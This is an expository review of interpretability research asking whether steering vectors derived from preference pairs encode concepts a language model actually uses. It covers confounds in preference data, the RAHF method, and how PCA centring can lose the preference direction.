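# Whether steering vectors derived from preference pairs encode concepts a language model uses

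## Preference pairs, activations and what "encoding a concept" can mean

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it runs, to change what the model writes. One way to obtain such a vector starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one of the two. Researchers record the model's internal activity on both answers, subtract one record from the other, and combine many such differences into a single vector. They name the vector after a preference or a value, such as helpfulness or politeness, and often say that it encodes that concept. "Encodes a concept" can mean several different things, and evidence for one meaning need not be evidence for another.

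### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector through a linear map, computes an output, and adds that output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A final linear map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

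Here, a token's activation at a given layer means the state of the stream at that point. It consists of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The open models Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B use 2,048 and 4,096. An activation is thus a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single number is special. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in individual numbers. A response has many tokens, so a researcher has to pick one activation to represent it, usually that of the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole response.

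### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant to move an appointment to Thursday. One response reads "Of course, I'd be glad to move it. Would ten o'clock on Thursday suit you?" and the other reads "Thursday, ten." If an annotator prefers the first, it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

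Developers collect such pairs mainly to train models towards answers that people like. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common procedure in which an annotator sees both responses and marks a preference on a scale, often of five points with a tie in the middle. Training then typically discards the strength of the preference and uses only which response won. The textbook also warns that the "chosen" response is only the one preferred over the alternative, and both may be wrong.

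People do not always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with only ten participants, who judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. A dataset that records only the preferred response gives strong and slight preferences equal weight.

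Language models now do much of the labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs, far more than annotators could check. People verified a comparatively small set under a strict protocol, language models labelled further pairs using the verified ones as examples, and a last stage ran without people, leaving 26 million curated pairs for training. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human and model judges show substantially different patterns of preference, and that model judges can rely on superficial features such as the length of a response. Some domains don't need a judge. In mathematics, for example, a correct solution can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The word "preference" in a dataset's name may therefore refer to a person's taste, a model's verdict or the result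 of an automatic check.

### How a preference becomes a direction

To learn from pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every item a strength p greater than zero and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Now write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of i. The result is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), which is the logistic function σ of the difference in scores. For a preference pair this means:

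P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output the score r. In the standard design they attach a small final layer, which multiplies each number in the last token's activation h by a weight and adds up the products: r = w·h. Training adjusts the weights w, and usually the rest of the model too, so that chosen responses outscore rejected ones. Putting the linear score into the formula gives:

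P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(w·(h_chosen − h_rejected))

The term in brackets is the pair's difference vector. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, conclude from this that a preference can be understood as a direction in activation space. A pair agrees with the preference when its difference vector points more toward w than away from it.

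A reward model uses the direction w by construction, since its output is w·h. An ordinary chat model has no such output. A researcher can still fit a w to its activations, but would then need to show that the model uses w to compute anything.

### Reading, steering and ablation

Let v be a direction that a researcher has extracted from many pairs. It may be the mean difference, the average of the difference vectors, or the first principal component, the direction along which those vectors vary most. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes what researchers can do with v.

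Reading takes the dot product v·h and uses it to predict some property, such as how polite the text is, without changing the activation. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction, and the later layers then process the altered activation. Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h / ‖v‖²)v, which removes the component of h along v. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), reading gives 3, steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4).

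Using the same v for all of this involves an assumption. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a vector for steering and a vector for reading are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If the first coordinate of the space is rescaled so that all its values double, the first number of a steering vector doubles too, but a reading vector must halve its first weight to return the same reading. Treating the two as the same object requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles in the space, and papers seldom state that choice. Yao and colleagues give the example of earlier work on refusal, which adds a vector at its full length in one experiment, projects out a rescaled copy in another, and counts both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. They do not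 think either operation is invalid, but they think the shared conclusion needs more argument.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect this to work is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single offset represented gender.

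The hypothesis has become very popular but is not very precise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows any given feature to be nonlinear. It also gives little support to any new case, since gender being linear in one model does not mean that politeness is linear in another.

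Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and data. How the feature is defined can by itself decide the result. Linear probes trained on a small model of the board game Othello could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes trained to tell "my" stones from "yours" reached 99%. Similarly, a model might not represent politeness itself but still represent whether a reply is warmer than the message it answers.

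The hypothesis also leaves other questions open. The mathematical arguments for it concern the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle of the network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between features that are represented linearly and features that are linearly accessible. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, but their directions then overlap, so a dot product with one direction also picks up some of the other features. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a feature has become decodable from the activations (the formation of a representation) and whether the rest of the computation relies on it (its use).

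### Five claims

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred pairs like the one about the appointment, with the polite answer chosen and the curt one rejected, and extracts a vector v from them. The statement "v encodes politeness" could mean any of the following.

1. Decoding: the reading v·h separates the polite answers from the curt ones.
2. Robust decoding: it still separates them in new data where politeness no longer goes together with length, format or whatever else differed in the original pairs.
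3. Control: adding v makes the model's replies more polite, and subtracting it makes them more curt.
4. Use: when nobody interferes, the model itself relies on v in settling how polite to be.
5. Specificity: v concerns politeness rather than a bundle of traits, and it is not one of many directions that would do equally well.

Decoding is a weak requirement. In the appointment pair, the polite answer is also several times longer than the curt one and contains a question. If the other pairs are similar, a vector that tracked only length would classify every pair correctly. Robust decoding requires pairs in which politeness doesn't coincide with length or with containing a question, such as a brief "Thursday at ten, thank you" and a long, cold lecture on patients who change their plans.

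Zou and colleagues caution that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. Control also doesn't guarantee decoding. A vector could make replies sound polite merely by raising the probability of "please" and "thank you" at the output, and be useless for telling whether a text the model has read was polite.

The claim of use is that, on an ordinary prompt, earlier layers write something about politeness along v, and later layers read it and act on it. This is what people most often mean by the model's own concept. Lee and colleagues count a decodable feature as used if intervening on it produces the corresponding change in output. That is close to control as defined here, and one may want stronger evidence, since a hard push along v can move the activations into a region that no ordinary text reaches. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*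 (2025) adopts a stricter standard from the philosophical literature, Harding's three criteria: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Under the third criterion, it must be possible for the stream to register "Thursday, ten" as polite and for the model to carry on as if it had been. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), standard probing bears only on the first criterion.

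A specific steering vector meets two conditions. First, it should leave other traits unchanged, so that making the assistant more polite does not also make it more agreeable or long-winded. Second, no other vector should work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) define this second condition precisely in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, which includes politeness among its test cases. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies of it, yields the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. They argue that anyone who says a vector represents a concept assumes the vector is identifiable. If a hundred different directions made the clinic's replies equally polite, we could not tell from the replies alone which of them, if any, the model uses.

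The purpose of a vector determines which of the claims matters. Zou and colleagues use reading vectors as monitors that score a model's answers for dishonesty token by token. Such a monitor most needs robust decoding, because one that tracked length instead would flag long answers as dishonest. It doesn't need control. It is less clear whether the model must also use the information the monitor reads. Information that the model carries but doesn't use may describe the text well enough and still predict poorly what the model will do next.

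For steering, a developer may need only control, provided the side effects are tolerable. A politeness vector that also makes the clinic's assistant agreeable might lead it to confirm an appointment that does not exist. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note that the field assumes from the outset that models represent the concepts it studies. They also list it as an advantage of steering that a successful intervention can raise confidence in having found the right representation. Whether this inference from control to use is sound matters a great deal where safety is at stake. A developer who ablates a direction for some harmful behaviour can be sure the behaviour will not return only if they know that the model relied on that direction and has no other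 way to produce the behaviour.

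## What differs between a preferred and a rejected response

A difference vector contains every difference between the chosen and rejected activations, whether or not it contributed to the preference. In the pair about the clinic appointment, both answers propose ten o'clock on Thursday, so most of that content cancels in the subtraction. The politeness, the extra words and the question mark remain.

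### What the subtraction keeps

For pair number i, one can write the difference vector as a sum:

d_i = s + c + e_i

Here s is the preference signal, the part of the difference due to the property the researcher has in mind. The term c is the part due to confounds that the pairs share, and e_i is the part specific to pair i. For example, in pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, correctness contributes s. If the correct solutions also tend to be longer and to number their steps, length and format contribute to c. A stray minus sign in one wrong solution contributes to e_i. Topic words usually contribute to e_i too, but they contribute to c if one topic appears mostly in the preferred responses or mostly in the rejected ones. The formula is an idealisation, since numbered steps may change the activation differently in a correct solution than in a wrong one, but it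 is accurate enough to show the effect of adding more data.

Averaging the difference vectors over n pairs gives the signal s, plus the confounds c, plus the average of the peculiarities e_i. If the peculiarities are independent and have mean zero, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 400 pairs it is about a twentieth of the size of a typical e_i. The sum s + c doesn't shrink, and such data can't separate s from c, because for any vector u, a signal s + u with confounds c − u would produce exactly the same difference vectors.

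We can separate s from c when the confound varies from pair to pair. Let b_i be 1 if only the chosen response is a list, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 if they are alike. Then d_i = s + b_i c + e_i, where c now stands for the effect of list formatting alone. Pairs with b_i = 1 average s + c, and pairs with b_i = −1 average s − c. Half the sum of these two averages is s, and half their difference is c. This method requires enough pairs in which only the rejected response is a list, and the researcher must already have identified list formatting as a possible confound. Averaging all the pairs instead gives s plus c times the mean of b_i.

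### What preference data reward

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Among the pairs that differ in the feature, the mean of b_i is therefore 0.31 for lists and about 0.09 for jargon. A feature's contribution to the mean difference also depends on how far it moves the activation. If, hypothetically, list formatting moved the activation four times as far as the quality people were judging, it would contribute more than the quality itself.

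Preferred responses also tend to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate in which a language model applied a single rule, to prefer the longer response. The rule reproduced 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often touch on contested topics. Sometimes people want the longer answer because it is longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that correcting reward models for length lowers their overall accuracy and more than doubles their failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. Length may therefore be part of the signal for a vector named "what annotators prefer", although it is a confound for one named "politeness".

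These counts cover only features that somebody thought to check. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) derived the features from the data instead. They turned each response into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, which is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Each dictionary had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

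In Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. A predictor that used only these sparse features to judge random pairs scored 0.672 on average, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. A short list of describable features therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what is predictable in the labels. These features describe the texts, so they don't show whether a particular chat model's activations reflect the same differences.

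One result shows how a topic can become a shared confound. Answers that stressed sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. A mean difference over these pairs would probably still point somewhat away from the topic, and adding it to a model might suppress sustainability in conversations where it is relevant.

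Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference only for features that vary within its pairs. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted for four answers reflecting diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content. A researcher who extracted a "values" direction from each dataset would therefore be subtracting responses that differ in different ways, regardless of which ones annotators preferred.

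Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. Averaging over a mixture of these datasets could nearly cancel the effect of humour, although people in every one of them cared about it. Preferences can also differ within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, about 18% of annotators seem to prefer paragraphs to lists, while the strong majority prefer lists.

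Agreement with the user is a more worrying candidate for c, because a vector that contains it could make a model more sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each response validated the user's claim. The chosen response was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of HH-RLHF pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but fell to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such contrasts partly to how each project recruited and instructed its annotators. Chatbot Arena's annotators were visitors voting for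 a favourite answer, while Community Alignment's were paid and thinking about values.

When a model judges the responses, its own biases can affect the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a preference label records which response won but not why. In one experiment, a Gemma model labelled pairs using a constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, report that raters of open preference datasets favour responses containing "rather than". The makers of UltraFeedback, a large dataset rated by GPT-4, randomly assigned instructions to the responding models, which allowed Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues to show that an instruction to be honest made the phrase more common. A vector built from answers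 written with and without that instruction would therefore contain a little of the phrase as well as any honesty.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze Gemma-2-2B and trained a small adapter that could only turn sparse-autoencoder features up or down at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback pairs annotated by a reward model. Training lowered the preference loss, which falls as the model more clearly favours chosen over rejected responses, from 6.99 to 2.58. Cancelling the adapter's changes to features about formatting and punctuation raised the loss to 5.12, while cancelling its changes to features about ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. In the 9B model, the loss after training was 2.46, and the same cancellations raised it to 3.21 and 2.67 respectively.

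The result has weaknesses. A language model sorted the features into these categories from short descriptions, and its sorting agreed only moderately with human sorting. The adapted models also wrote much worse. In a standard comparison against reference answers, the 2B model's win rate fell from 8.48% to 0.98%. The experiment may therefore show what is easiest to exploit in these pairs more than what a well-trained model learns from them, but what is easiest to exploit is the concern when extracting a direction.

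### Four ways of building pairs

Researchers can partly control c by choosing what to hold fixed. Current designs also differ in whose preference the label records.

| What the pair contrasts | What stays the same | What can differ besides the preference | Whose preference the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses to one prompt | The prompt | Length, format, tone, topic | The annotator's |
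| One response under opposite instructions | The response | The wording of the instructions | Nobody's directly: the researcher sets the label by writing the instruction |
| Two scenarios that people have ranked, in a template that names the concept | The template | Anything in the scenarios | That of the people who ranked them |
| Options between which the model itself chose | The format of the question | The content and order of the options | The model's |

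Pairs of different responses are the most natural material but the least controlled. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025), for example, uses 100 pairs from datasets built around correctness in mathematics or code. Whatever the source of the labels, the model whose activations the researcher records only reads two texts that somebody else has ranked, and it might have ranked them the other way.

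Running the same response under opposite instructions removes the differences between texts. Length, format and topic stay the same, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction that precedes the response. But if one instruction contains "honest" and the other "dishonest", the difference vector may reflect the model's understanding of the instruction or just the presence of those two words.

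A researcher can use a template such as "The amount of happiness in this scenario is" and record the model's activation at the last word. This helps the activation reflect the named concept, but the researcher has chosen that concept in advance, and the scenarios can still differ in many other ways. Only pairs built from the model's own choices have labels that record the model's preference in the ordinary sense, and even then the model may choose an option because it is listed first.

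A less drastic way to control a confound is to rewrite the texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original, so both should contain any traces of rewriting. Across five features, including length and vagueness, the correlation between a feature and the preference averaged −0.12 for human judges and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions that the reward model favoured. Such pairs would also be useful for steering vectors, because researchers could use them to estimate a confound's direction separately and measure how much of the main vector lies along it.

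### Pairs without time words

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, encodes a preference for long-term over short-term outcomes. They built 500 explicit pairs and 500 implicit pairs. The options in an explicit pair mention time, for example a plan for next week and a plan for the next decade, so a direction that separates them could partly encode the words "week" and "decade" rather than the preference. The options in an implicit pair don't mention time, for example patching a leaking pipe and replacing the plumbing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts without explicit time cues to bring out the model's preference when no time horizon is given.

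Linear probes were most accurate at layer 26, where they reached 99.2%, but steering at that layer had little effect. Steering worked best at layer 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term rather than a short-term completion by about 3.4.

Pairs written without time words still differ in more than time. Patching a leak, for example, is also more urgent and more concrete than replacing the plumbing, so a direction for urgency could separate many such pairs. When the researchers steered open-ended writing, it moved towards strategic planning in one direction and towards triage in the other, which is consistent with a direction for either time or urgency. They list urgency and emotion among the neighbouring concepts that future work should disentangle.

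Preferred and rejected responses may also differ in the position of the option they choose. In a separate test, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, yet the model picked the larger sum 47 to 53% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced this to the order of the options and found that the size of the reward hardly mattered. Without a stated deadline, the model's preference was stable when they swapped the order. If a researcher had used the model's choices under a deadline as labels for patience, the labels would have reflected the options' positions instead.

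### Representation Alignment from Human Feedback

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known paper to apply the design with one response and two instructions to preference data. Its method, Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF), trains a model on the preferences before taking differences.

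The starting model was LLaMA2-7B, already fine-tuned on an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and the preferences came from UltraFeedback. In the single-model version, each response comes after one of two instructions, the first describing a good, respectful and honest assistant and the second a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. Training makes the chosen response more probable under the first instruction and the rejected response more probable under the second. In the two-model version, one copy of the model trains on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.

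Next, the researchers take a query q and a single response r and run them with both instructions, p+ and p−. At layer l they record the activations A at each token and subtract:

v_l = A_l(p+, q, r) − A_l(p−, q, r)

In the two-model version, each instruction goes to its own model. The resulting v_l varies across tokens and responses. Liu and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the starting model rather than condensing v_l into a single direction. They train it so that the activations at selected layers between 10 and 20 match the original activations plus 5 times v_l.

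They compared the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten.

| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| RAHF, two models | 5.74 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model | 5.68 |
| RAHF, single model | 5.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 4.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses only | 4.77 |
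| LORRA, a similar adapter without preference training | 4.41 |

The two-model version leads DPO by only 0.06 points, and the single-model version scores below DPO. GPT-4 had also rated the training pairs, so the scores partly measure how well each method learned to produce responses GPT-4 rates highly. Six human volunteers provided some independent support, preferring the two-model version in 35% of comparisons and DPO in 22%, with the rest tied.

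The comparison with LORRA matters more for interpretation. Both methods contrast instructions and train an adapter on the differences, but LORRA omits the training on preferences and scores more than a point lower. Liu and colleagues expected this, arguing that a model without alignment training needs explicit guidance about human preferences before its activations will reveal them. Another possible explanation is that the training created the difference. In the single-model version, the training objective directly rewards the model for treating a response differently under the two instructions, so one would expect the activations to differ after successful training, whether or not the original model had any comparable representation.

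A further problem with the two-model version is that it runs the same text through two sets of weights, so v_l includes every difference between the models, whether or not it relates to preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that separate training may misalign the two activation spaces.

There is some evidence that the starting model could already respond to such a shift in activations. The adapter's target covers layers only up to about the twentieth of 32, so training should leave the later ones unchanged, and those layers turned the shifted activations into answers that judges preferred. This is evidence of control, but it doesn't show that the starting model ever produced the shift on its own, as the claim of use requires. Use is much more plausible for the model trained in the first step, because training built the dependence in.

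A direct test would check whether the differences from the trained model also separate chosen from rejected responses in the starting model, on pairs that neither model has trained on. If they did, it would seem more likely that training amplifies something already present. The closest evidence in the paper is a two-dimensional plot of activations at layer 22, where training on chosen responses and training on rejected responses shift the activations away from the starting model's in different directions. Training could produce that plot whether it amplified an existing distinction or created a new one.

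## How principal component analysis chooses a direction, and when it misses the preference

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback keeps a separate difference vector for every token of every response. A steering vector is a single direction, so researchers have to condense hundreds of difference vectors into one. They can take the mean, or they can use principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction of greatest variance without any information about which property they meant to contrast. That direction may represent the preference, but it may also represent length or topic. The result depends on how large the preference difference is compared with everything else that varies, and on whether the software first subtracts the average of the difference vectors, which papers tend to mention only in passing.

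### Linear Artificial Tomography

Much of the work that uses PCA follows Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), a procedure that Zou and colleagues modelled on brain imaging. To study a concept, LAT begins by adding a template that names it, such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", after a question and an answer. Zou and colleagues say that without such a template, even striking examples may not produce a clear response. For behaviours such as lying, LAT instead runs the same text after two opposite instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person.

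Next, the researcher records an activation for each text. For concepts, LAT uses the last token by default, and the choice of token affects what the direction captures. Zou and colleagues tested a Llama-2 7B chat model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added a random guess from the user about how truthful each answer was. The guess lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 37.9% when they read the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% when they read a token inside the word "truthfulness". The model prepares its reply at the last token, so the activation there plausibly carries the user's suggestion as well as the model's own assessment.

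LAT then groups the texts into pairs, generally 5 to 128 of them. By default the pairing is random and ignores labels, so a pair may contain one true and one false answer or two of the same kind. The researcher subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, normalises the difference, and applies PCA to the results. If normalising means scaling every difference to length one, it keeps a few unusually large differences from dominating the analysis. PCA can return many components, and some researchers treat the later ones as separate preferences, but LAT keeps only the first as its reading vector v.

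PCA can't distinguish v from −v, because a set of points varies equally along both. The researcher therefore needs labelled examples to decide which end means "true". Labels also help choose the layer, and in one TruthfulQA test Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled examples for both purposes. Their description of LAT as unsupervised applies only to the search for candidate directions. The choice among candidates can affect accuracy a lot. With six example questions and the 13B chat model, accuracy averaged 54.2% at the layer that did best on the examples and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test.

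The procedure often works. LAT correctly answered an average of 59.2% of the questions in OpenbookQA, a science test, across three sizes of Llama-2, compared with 48.4% when the researchers put the same examples in the prompt and let the model answer. The advantage on CommonsenseQA was less than one percentage point. On TruthfulQA, directions derived from three sources of examples had average accuracies between 56.8% and 60.7%, compared with 32.3% for the standard way of scoring the model's answers. Zou and colleagues take the similar accuracies across sources as a sign that the model has a consistent internal concept of truth. Similar directions would be stronger evidence, since two quite different directions can be equally accurate.

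A small fraction of runs did much worse than average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to samples that happened to contain "other superficial features that are captured by the first dimension of PCA", and they note that there are far fewer examples than activation dimensions. More examples would make such accidents rarer. But if length varies more than truthfulness across all such texts, a larger sample would make PCA more likely to pick length.

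### What subtracting the average removes

The formula for difference vectors in the previous section had a preference signal s, shared confounds c and a part e_i specific to each pair. Write μ for s + c, the part that all the pairs share:

d_i = μ + e_i

The e_i average to zero, so μ is the mean difference. Their covariance matrix is Σ, so their variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu.

Ordinary PCA subtracts the average from every vector, a step known as centring, and then finds the direction with the largest variance in what remains. Suppose every d_i points from the rejected response to the chosen one. Their average is μ, so centring removes the shift that all the pairs share and leaves only the e_i. PCA then returns the direction in which Σ is largest. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if every pair differed by exactly the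 same vector, nothing would remain after centring and the first component would be undefined.

Centred PCA can still find the preference if some pairs show it much more strongly than others. For example, some polite replies may be only slightly more polite than the rejected ones, and others much more polite. The e_i then vary along politeness, and this may be the largest variation in the set. But PCA would be detecting the uneven contrast, so making the pairs more uniform would make the direction harder to find.

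In *Two bugs in repeng*, the programmer bamdad describes a case where repeng, an open-source library for steering vectors, removed the concept by centring the data. Every pair in the dataset had the same positive example, so the difference vectors varied only because the negative examples did. The library's first component was therefore the first component of the negative examples alone, with a cosine of 1.000 at every layer (a cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are perpendicular). The library's directions from two halves of the data agreed poorly, with cosines of about 0.1 to 0.4, whereas the mean differences from the two halves had a cosine of about 0.98. bamdad limits the complaint to datasets with a constant positive example. When the positive examples vary, centring still removes the mean difference μ, but the pairs may also vary in how strongly they contrast,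 which can bring the concept back.

### Reversing half of the pairs

A simple remedy is to reverse half of the difference vectors, so that half point from rejected to chosen and half from chosen to rejected. Their average is then close to zero, and centring has almost nothing to remove. Reversing a vector doesn't change its contribution to the variance, because (−μ)(−μ)ᵀ = μμᵀ. PCA now works on the matrix

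μμᵀ + Σ

and the variance along u is (u·μ)² + uᵀΣu. Skipping the subtraction gives the same matrix, so "uncentred PCA" here covers both. The preference shift now counts, but it has to compete. If the e_i scattered equally in every direction, μ would win with enough pairs, however small it was. Real activations scatter unevenly, and μ has to be large enough to outweigh the widest scatter.

For behaviours such as lying, LAT multiplies every second difference by −1, which achieves this balance. For concepts, it pairs texts at random, which preserves less of the shift. If half of the texts are true, about half of the random pairs contain two texts of the same kind, so μμᵀ contributes only half as much. The two texts in a random pair also differ in topic, length and much else, which increases Σ. This fits Zou and colleagues' report that differences work better when the texts in a pair are similar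 apart from the concept.

The balance need not be exact. If a share p of the difference vectors points from rejected to chosen, μμᵀ has weight 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split, 0.96 for a 60–40 split and 0.36 for a 90–10 split. Very small samples are riskier because all the differences may point the same way, and centring then removes μ completely. For five preference pairs in random order, the probability of this is one in sixteen.

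Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, used the reversal to find a direction from slow to fast reasoning. For each of several thousand mathematics problems, they collected a concise solution and a deliberate one from the same model. They computed 4,000 difference vectors, reversed half of them, took the first component and then set its sign. On 2,000 further pairs, the component separated fast from slow solutions almost perfectly in some of the later layers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, adding it at the highest strength shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions from about 3,400 tokens to 1,400 on average and lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 81.1%.

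The shared shift was evidently large here, but it included more than speed. The model's shortest solutions tended to open with "To" or "First" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright", and the researchers got fast solutions by forcing the model to start with "To". They kept the two texts in each pair to about the same length so that the last token's position would not contribute. The texts still differed in tone and wording, so μ contains those differences too.

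### Midpoints, overall averages and software

Another way to keep μ is to centre each pair on its own midpoint. Suppose the chosen activation is (5, 9) and the rejected one is (3, 4). The midpoint is (4, 6.5), and subtracting it leaves (1, 2.5) and (−1, −2.5), which are plus and minus half the difference vector. Every pair leaves two opposite points like these, so the centred data average to zero and their covariance matrix is (μμᵀ + Σ)/4. Dividing by four doesn't change which direction PCA chooses, so pair-centred PCA chooses the same direction as uncentred PCA on the difference vectors.

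Subtracting one overall average from all the activations is a different analysis. The midpoints then stay in the data, and PCA works on

C + (μμᵀ + Σ)/4

where C is the covariance matrix of the midpoints. Two answers about moving an appointment have a midpoint far from that of two answers about chemistry, so C contains the variation in topic that subtraction within pairs would have cancelled. The preference has to compete with that as well.

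These two analyses are easy to confuse in print. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) extract a refusal vector from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by combining 100 instructions with 100 typical openings for refusing or complying. Their formula subtracts half the sum of the positive and negative activations, which suggests a midpoint for each pair, but their text describes the same quantity as the mean of all the examples, which suggests one overall average.

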